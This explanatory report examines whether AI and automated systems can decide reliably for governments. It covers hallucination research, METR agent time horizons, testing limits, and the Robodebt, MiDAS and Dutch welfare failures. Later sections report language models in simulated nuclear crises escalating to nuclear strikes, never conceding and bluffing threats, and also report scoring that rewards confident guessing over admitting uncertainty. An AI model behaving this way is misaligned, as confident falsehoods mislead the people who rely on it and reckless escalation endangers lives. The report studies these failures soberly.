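The harm the 95% test does depends on what happens after it flags a claim. If an official then checks the claim carefully, the test is useful, since the office can find 95% of the frauds by checking 59,000 claims instead of a million. If the flag stops the payment, 49,500 honest people lose their income. Running the same test again wouldn't clear many of them, because it would probably make the same mistake for the same reason.

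### Why language models make things up

Language models also sometimes state falsehoods confidently and in detail, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They trace the problem to both main stages of training. In the first, called pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge collection of text so that it assigns high probability to the kinds of sentences found there. Kalai and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this text contains no errors. They then compare writing a true sentence with an apparently easier task, judging whether a given sentence is true. A model that could reliably write only true sentences could also do the judging, since it would give false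 sentences very low probability. They prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is its error rate when used to judge whether sentences are valid. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, and pretraining tends to make it small. A model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones will therefore write false ones.

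Birthdays are hard for a model to learn because they follow no pattern. A model can learn Einstein's from many repetitions, but it has little evidence for a date that appeared only once, in an obituary. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Other errors disappear with a better model. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered either "two" or "three". The company's R1 model, which works through problems in writing before it answers, reliably spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

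The second stage, post-training, should teach a model to express uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

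"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. A correct answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A guess with a 50% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −4, so the model does better to say that it doesn't know.

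However, a system that abstains to avoid errors also gives fewer correct answers. Suppose citizens ask a government chatbot 1,000 questions. It has a 99% chance of answering each of 800 questions correctly and a 30% chance for each of the other 200. If it answers everything, it will get 852 right and 148 wrong on average. If it declines the 200 hard questions, it will average 792 right and only 8 wrong. Declining is much safer, but it lowers the chatbot's accuracy score, and an official has to help the 200 people who still need an answer.

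Hallucination is therefore not inevitable in every system. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers could easily build one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". Such a system could not do most of what people want from a language model.

The theory also explains little about where truth comes from. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version, which Kalai published with Santosh Vempala in 2024, a "fact" is any statement that can occur in the source documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one, but not when it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, but it still assumes that the training text is accurate. Government files contain mistakes,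 so a model trained on them would probably do worse.

### Long tasks

Agents carry out long chains of actions, so small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing a 1,000-step task is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, it would need to get each step right about 99.999% of the time.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never repairs them, but agents can often check their work. If they catch and fix nine mistakes out of ten, the chance of success rises from 37% to about 90%. However, an agent can't always undo a payment or a letter sent to the wrong person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps.

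METR measures this with a "time horizon". It gives agents software tasks, records how long skilled people need for the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long agents work, and agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

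These horizons have grown quickly. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its task set has too few tasks that the best models can't do.

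The 80% horizon is more relevant to government, and it is much shorter. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Even at 80%, one task in five fails. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a 50% standard "does not address reliable performance". METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects higher-reliability horizons to grow at a similar rate, which is plausible but untested.

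Repeating a failed task doesn't always help either. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An office that ran GPT-5 five times on each task and took the most common answer would still get the tasks it always fails wrong.

Government work is also messier than these tests. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that software can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, and mistakes are penalised in very few. The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from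 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which included longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly where software can check the answer but remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

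Agents also fail often at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By type of work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run the company's models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real jobs. The success rates are rising fast but are still far below what a government would need to leave an agent unsupervised on tasks of two to eight hours, at least where mistakes would be serious.

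### What testing and proof can establish

Testing can put a limit on how often a system errs, but no amount of it can show that the system never does. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a million, testers need this chance to be no more than 5% when *p* is one in a million. That takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million.

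An office with a million claims a year would need three years of perfect decisions, and it would need to know the right answer to every claim. If the auditors who supply the answers are wrong once in a thousand cases, they will disagree with a perfect system thousands of times, and nobody could tell from the totals whether the auditors or the system made the mistakes.

The trials must also resemble the cases the system will face later. Testing on three million ordinary claims shows little about how the system will handle a claimant with two nationalities and a business abroad, and a change in the law could make all three million out of date. After the model is updated, testers can't assume the old results still apply.

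Mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. In formal verification, engineers state a property precisely and prove that a program has it for every permitted input. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof assumes that the hardware works properly.

Researchers have also proved that some small neural networks will not make particular errors. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues examined experimental networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that a network would never indicate that the way was clear in a defined range of situations where another aircraft was approaching head-on. Today's language models are far larger, and nobody has a comparable proof of how one will behave across everything people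 might ask it.

Proof would have limits even for a small system. Engineers could prove that a benefits system never pays more than the legal maximum, or that it never stops a payment before sending a letter. They can't prove that it never refuses an honest person, because an honest person and a liar could have identical files. Like any check against a specification, a proof also wouldn't reveal a mistake in the specification itself, such as using last year's legal maximum.

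Proof is most useful for verifying firm limits around a learning system. A short rule-based program could block any payment above a set maximum, whatever the model recommends, and engineers could verify that program completely. The model could still make mistakes on payments below the maximum.

### People make mistakes too

Defenders of machine decisions can accept all of this and reply that officials have the same problems. Officials also work with missing facts and outdated experience, and nobody has tested them on three million cases. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than they do, rejecting it for being imperfect leads to more mistakes.

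Bail decisions provide some of the best evidence for this reply. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, largely by predicting what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City and simulated the results of letting it make the decisions. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The simulated policy could also reduce racial disparities.

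In the main analysis, "crime" means failing to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. But every category of crime fell in the simulation, including violent crime. This partly answers the objection that judges may have been trying to prevent something other than what the algorithm predicted.

A harder problem is that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may have jailed some of them for good reasons that don't appear in the records, such as their behaviour in court. Courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and Kleinberg and colleagues used this to partly address the problem. They took defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record. The algorithm chose the riskiest of them to jail until its jailing rate matched that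 of stricter judges, and the researchers compared the crime that remained under the algorithm with the crime that remained under those judges.

Later research supports the finding that judges make avoidable errors. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour, according to Courthouse News. However, algorithms do not always have a large advantage over people. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which ordinary people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend. They were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%, so both were wrong more than a third of the time. The paper's own repeat of the experiment gave similar results, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets.

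The bail study is good evidence that a machine could predict better than judges on average, but it does not support the idea of an error-free machine, since about three-quarters of the crime remained even in the best simulated result. The study was also a simulation, and in practice judges might have ignored the algorithm's advice and defendants and lawyers might have adapted to it. A single algorithm used in every courtroom would also have repeated its mistakes in all of them.

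A court that let the algorithm decide would also miss some of its errors. The court would find out when someone it released disappeared, but not when someone it jailed would have come back. Such unseen errors are serious because even a few days in jail can lead people to lose their jobs and make them more likely to plead guilty, according to the Minneapolis Fed. To measure how often these mistakes happen, the court would have to release some of the people the algorithm would jail and accept that some of them would not return.

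## What happened when public agencies let automated systems decide?

Researchers only simulated the New York bail algorithm's decisions, but governments elsewhere have used software to make decisions about real people, and courts, auditors and public inquiries have examined the consequences. Two of the best-known failures, in Australia and Michigan, involved rule-based systems. Two Dutch systems learned from data, and one did far less harm than the other.

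### Robodebt

Australia pays welfare benefits every fortnight, based on what recipients report earning in that fortnight. The tax office also has records of their pay, but often only as a total for the year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began to compare the two automatically, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. If the figures didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain why, the software spread the annual total evenly over the year, recalculated the benefit and produced a debt. The scheme checked payments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that finished in 2023.

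Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, when she earns nothing. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$200.

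| Each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayments add up to A$5,200. The woman reported her income honestly and owes nothing.

Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that income averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year. It worked particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, but thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

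Robodebt's software did not learn from data, and its arithmetic was correct. It failed because the rule it was specified to apply was not the rule in the law. The scheme also left recipients to find payslips when figures didn't match, sometimes for jobs they had held years before. Previously, officials had asked employers for them.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the scheme continued until November 2019, despite heavy criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunal members ruled against individual debts from 2017 onwards, but the department accepted those losses without changing its method. A recipient, Deanna Amato, finally stopped the scheme with a Federal Court case in which the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

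Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court said in 2021 that the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission later called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that it had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

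The Australian government refunded the money it had collected through the robodebt scheme, cancelled the remaining debts and paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. Victims then appealed against that settlement because of evidence from the Royal Commission. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, counts about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. Those who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

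The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, but that includes roughly A$1 billion in false debts that nobody had paid.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and added heavy penalties. In October 2013 it launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared unemployment claims with employers' records. MiDAS was also mainly rule-based. In 2019 a federal appeals court described it as using "logic trees", which lead from one yes-or-no question to the next.

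Some of the discrepancies MiDAS found were false because the software had spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with annual earnings. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that people no longer opened once they had found work. If a claimant didn't reply within ten days, the software could infer deliberate deception and find them guilty of fraud with no official involved.

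The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 plus interest. The state could collect from wages and tax refunds, and many people first heard of the accusation when the state began taking their money.

Claimants and their lawyers sued in 2015, and the agency stopped fully automatic fraud findings that year. It later reviewed 62,784 findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. Of the 40,195 that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases.

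The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so we can't conclude that staff halved the error rate. Even with staff involved, the error rate was 44%, so adding people to a process that starts from a bad accusation can help very little.

The agency refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed victims to seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

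### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a machine-learning system to choose which applications staff should check. Developers had trained the model on past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the system gave them no reasons for the scores.

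A model like this can reinforce its own bias. If officials check foreign parents more often, they will find more of those parents' mistakes. If developers then train the next version on the results, foreign parents will look riskier still, even if Dutch parents make just as many mistakes.

The model was only part of the scandal, and probably not the worst part. Officials demanded the whole allowance back over small faults, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. A mother who had received €12,000 but couldn't prove she had paid her €500 share might have to repay the full amount. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also picked out many families without the model. In the case that brought the scandal to light, they investigated one childminding agency and stopped the allowances of about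 300 families who used it.

The national ombudsman criticised that case in 2017, and a lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament kept pursuing it. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

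The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. By 2025 it had recognised about 40,000, though nobody knows how many of them the model had selected. The case is good evidence that a learning system can direct suspicion at the wrong people, but it does not show how much of the damage would have happened without the model.

### Smart Check

Amsterdam knew this history when it developed Smart Check, a machine-learning system for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published an account of the project in 2025. The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They used 15 characteristics of applicants, left out nationality and gender, and chose a type of model whose scores staff could break down and inspect. The city also consulted outside experts and a council representing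 benefit recipients, and the council opposed the project.

Tests before the launch showed that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. Leaving nationality out of the model had not prevented this, because other characteristics can reveal it indirectly. The developers changed how much weight each past case had in training, and the gap shrank.

In 2023 Amsterdam tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, so the bias had partly reversed. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city dropped it.

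The small amount of data probably explains part of this. A few unusual cases can strongly affect what a model learns about a group, as with the beekeepers in the benefits example. The past investigations were also a biased sample, because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate.

Nothing had to be repaid in Amsterdam, because a flag led only to an investigation by a caseworker. The city spent roughly half a million euros on the project. It also compared its model with caseworkers on live applications before relying on it, which Michigan evidently had not done. Good intentions and careful design were not enough to produce a fair and accurate model here, though one small model can't show that it is impossible to build one.

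### Diella

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced Diella, an AI system with an animated face, as the minister in charge of public procurement (the state's buying of goods and services). He promised that tenders, in which companies bid for public contracts, would be "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped people use government services.

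Diella's legal status is much more ordinary than the title of virtual minister suggests, because the presidential decree that appointed the government made Rama himself responsible for creating and running it. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that opposition politicians still asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud. Rama had already said that he was not delegating final decisions to Diella.

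As far as anyone outside the government can tell, Diella doesn't make decisions about tenders. DW found no evidence that it has a true decision-making role, and the IT expert Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to allow AI to help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions, suspend and restart tenders after complaints, and monitor contracts. But Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania, a Roadmap for Balanced Innovation*, points out that the amendments don't establish who is liable when something goes wrong. She also expects the state to buy a different AI system for procurement, and finds the claim that AI will reduce corruption unsubstantiated.

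Government statements from 2026 confirm that the procurement system doesn't exist yet. In Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*, Rama says experts have written 450 pages of technical specifications and the government is ready to start building. The system is supposed to collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers, help set the maximum price of a contract and evaluate bids. Anyone who objects could have the whole process reviewed manually. In Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister gives a target of autumn the following year, apparently 2027, for using AI in procurement.

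Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement on 17 November 2026, the date given in Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026), and again said that the government was ready to start building the system. The official account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*, adds that people will still make the decisions. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama also announced a second AI assistant, Gjoni, and repeated that people would be able to check the process by hand. Leaving decisions to people is a sensible retreat from the idea of a machine that awards contracts, but it also undermines the original promise, because those people can still take bribes.

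Meanwhile, Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors were investigating the National Agency for the Information Society, which built Diella, and put its director and deputy director under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Courts have not tested these allegations, and nobody had been indicted by August 2026. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

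Automating procurement would not by itself prevent the kind of corruption alleged in the AKSHI tender case. Prosecutors suspect that officials set unlawful criteria to favour certain companies, and that others pressured rival bidders to withdraw their appeals, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. Software that scored every bid perfectly against rigged criteria would still choose the rigged winner, and it couldn't correct a tender if the losing company was too frightened to complain. AI might still help by comparing criteria across thousands of tenders and flagging those that only one company can meet, provided that someone independent checks them. Brojka warns that a model trained on old tenders could learn to favour companies that once benefited from corruption.

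No one has published a measured effect of Diella on corruption, prices or competition. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports government figures of about 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents, which show only that people use the chatbot. Rama also points out that 23.5% of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, compared with an EU average of 32.3%. The lower rate may be a real achievement, but the procurement system can't have caused it because the government hasn't built that system yet.

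### Consult

When UK ministers consult the public on a policy, officials may have to read thousands of written answers and count how often each argument appears. The Incubator for AI, a team inside the government, built a tool called Consult to do much of this with language models. Consult proposes a list of themes from the responses, and officials correct the list. It then assigns responses to themes, and officials check the results.

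In 2025 the Scottish Government used it on more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures such as fillers. The UK government announced that Consult's results were nearly identical to those of officials. The team's evaluation gave it an F1 score of about 0.76, which sounds less impressive. F1 combines precision, the share of the tool's theme assignments that are right, with recall, the share of right assignments that it finds:

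F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both claims can be true, because the two kinds of error can cancel out in the total. Suppose 500 of 2,000 responses mention cost. The tool finds 380 of them, misses 120 and wrongly adds 120 others. Its precision and recall are both only 0.76, but its total of 500 is correct. That may be good enough for a minister who wants to know what worries the public. A benefits office that made the same errors would pay 120 ineligible people and refuse 120 eligible ones.

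The errors won't always cancel out. For example, if the tool tends to miss responses written in poor English, it will undercount the concerns of the people who wrote them. The accuracy figures also come from the team that built Consult. If the officials who checked the tool's answers saw them before making their own choices, they may have accepted some they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

The government later used Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. It says that this took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Its claim that Consult could save officials 75,000 days of work a year is a projection.

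### What made the difference

Which of these projects went badly had much more to do with what happened after the software produced its answer than with whether the software had learned from data.

| System | Type | What its output led to | Who had to find the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Rules | A debt | The recipient |
| MiDAS | Mainly rules | A fraud finding and a penalty | The claimant, within ten days |
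| Dutch childcare model | Learned | A check, which could lead to a demand for the whole allowance | Mostly the parent |
| Smart Check | Learned | An investigation | The city |
| Consult | Learned (language model) | An entry in a summary | Nobody stood accused |

The first difference is whether the agency can undo a mistake. Officials can rerun Consult overnight if they find a bad theme. Australia could refund a false debt, but a refund doesn't restore a home or a marriage lost in the meantime. An agency could make many mistakes easier to reverse by not taking any money until a person has confirmed the debt.

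The burden of proof matters just as much. Suppose software wrongly flags 1,000 honest people and 300 of them never reply, perhaps because the letter went to an old address. If the agency treats silence as proof of a debt, it bills all 300. If it must first obtain payslips from their employers, it can clear most of them without a reply. But that takes officials' time, and saving that time was much of the reason to automate. Robodebt looked cheap partly because recipients were doing unpaid work that officials used to do.

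Appeals protect people only if the agency learns from them. When an appeal overturns a rule-based system's decision, the same fault has probably affected everybody with similar records, whereas an official's mistake may be limited to one case. Australia's department treated each defeat as a single case and kept using averaging for another two years. It could have stopped to check the method after the first few defeats.

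Even without appeals, Michigan could have found its problem in a day by rechecking ten automatic fraud findings at random. If 85% of the findings are wrong, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.15^10, or about six in a billion. The worst failures in this history were obvious enough to detect this way, but rarer errors need larger samples, especially when the base rate of fraud is low.

One advantage of automation is that the people harmed by its errors can be easier to find. Once the Australian government admitted that income averaging was unlawful, it could search its records for those affected. If 500 officials had each misjudged cases in their own way, nobody could have found all the victims with one search.

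### The cases nobody hears about

These cases are a poor guide to how often government software fails, because journalists and inquiries investigate disasters, not systems that pay the right people on time. Rama said in November that one failed operation becomes news while 60,000 successful ones a year do not. He was right about the news coverage, though he was defending his own government's record.

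Some little-publicized successes use almost the same method as Robodebt. Denmark's tax authority calculates most people's tax automatically from figures that employers and banks report, and taxpayers can correct the result online. The system compares annual income with an annual tax, so it doesn't have to estimate what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. In procurement, Brojka mentions that Brazil uses a system called Alice to detect possible fraud in tenders, and that Portugal's Court of Auditors uses AI to make up for limited staff. But such lists have the opposite bias, since they usually rely on what agencies and suppliers choose to publish.

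Failures can also go unnoticed. Some people pay a false debt because disputing it would cost more, and others never apply for a benefit again. Robodebt came to light because it affected hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom found lawyers, but journalists may never notice a system that wrongs 200 people a year.

To estimate the real failure rate, researchers would need a list of every system agencies have used, including those they abandoned, and an independent check of a random sample of decisions from each. Some governments, including those of the UK and the Netherlands, now publish registers of the algorithms they use. These show what each system is for, but rarely how many of its decisions were wrong.

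## Could they keep the peace?

The decisions described so far affected people living under the government that made them. Governments must also deal with rival states, which don't accept their rulings, and a mistake with them can start a war.

To keep the peace, a machine would have to judge the intentions of rivals who may be bluffing or undecided. It would have to negotiate terms that both sides prefer to fighting, and hold back when a warning of attack might be false. Its goal would also be hard to specify. A machine told only to avoid war could surrender at the first threat, while one told only to protect its country's territory could start a war over a disputed hill.

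A machine-learning system would also have little data to learn from. Nuclear-armed states have had crises but have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so there is no record of which threats or warnings would have led to one.

### A false alarm in 1983

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on night duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow where computers searched satellite data for American missile launches. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes a siren and a red display that read "LAUNCH". The system rated the warning highly reliable and then reported more missiles, five in all according to an article held by the National Security Archive. Petrov had learned in training that a real attack would involve hundreds, and radar had not confirmed the launches. He called his commanders and reported a false alarm. History Hit's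 *Stanislav Petrov* attributes the false alarm to sunlight on high-altitude clouds confusing the satellites.

It is doubtful that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, although many accounts conclude that he did. Pavel Podvig, who researches Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that "nobody would've launched anything based on that information". The alert went automatically to several higher command centres, and Podvig says Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own soil before firing. Still, nobody knows what those command centres would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack, and Petrov didn't know at the time either.

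The incident is good evidence that a warning system can give a false alarm with high confidence and that a person can notice the error. Engineers could add Petrov's checks to the software, such as requiring confirmation from radar, but they couldn't list in advance every reason to doubt an alarm. The incident is weaker evidence that people are reliable, because it involved one officer on one night. Another officer might have shown automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, and believed the computer.

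As with benefit fraud, real cases are so rare that most alarms will be false. An officer who dismissed every alarm would almost always be right, but would miss the real cases the system is meant to catch.

### Twenty-one simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how language models behave in a nuclear crisis. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

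On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and chose one to take, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. Each side had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through diplomatic protests, conventional war and nuclear threats to a nuclear attack on population centres. Payne ranked the options by severity, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Once a model's action reached the nuclear part of the scale, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. Only the model that had made the move would know it was an accident.

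In 95% of games, at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use, meaning a strike on a military target. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic attack, which would destroy the enemy's cities. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical use or above | Strategic threat or above | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
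| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

News reports disagree about what the 95% figure measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* applies it to nuclear strikes. Payne's paper reports nuclear strikes in 95% of games and nuclear signals by both sides in 95% of games. The figure for strikes may be slightly too high, because it counts every action ranked at or above a limited strike, and two of the higher-ranked options are only threats.

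Full strategic war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two were accidents, in which GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the simulation escalated it.

No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which is arguably a withdrawal too and accounted for 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

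GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it crossed the threshold for nuclear use in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold in all eight and won six. On the last turn of a game it was losing, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

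The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. One told the players that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and another that defeat would mean prison or execution for their leaders. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. Either way, a government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in the calmer games would have badly misjudged it.

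The models also misjudged each other. They often predicted an opponent's moves well, but Gemini twice predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back just before GPT-5.2 escalated drastically. GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it did, and Gemini based its predictions on that record. In one of these games, Gemini had written that the repeated threats might hide a real strike.

The rules help to explain the aggression. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a big enough lead won the game. Combat reduced both sides' forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect who won. A model that never conceded may therefore have been competently pursuing the wrong aim, which would be a specification failure. Only one game stayed well below nuclear use. In it, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling,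 though the same restraint lost games against opponents that didn't share it.

### The same question five times

A larger study found much less support for nuclear weapons. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. The team was from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by changing which country was making the decision and adding sentences to some of them. They put each question to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

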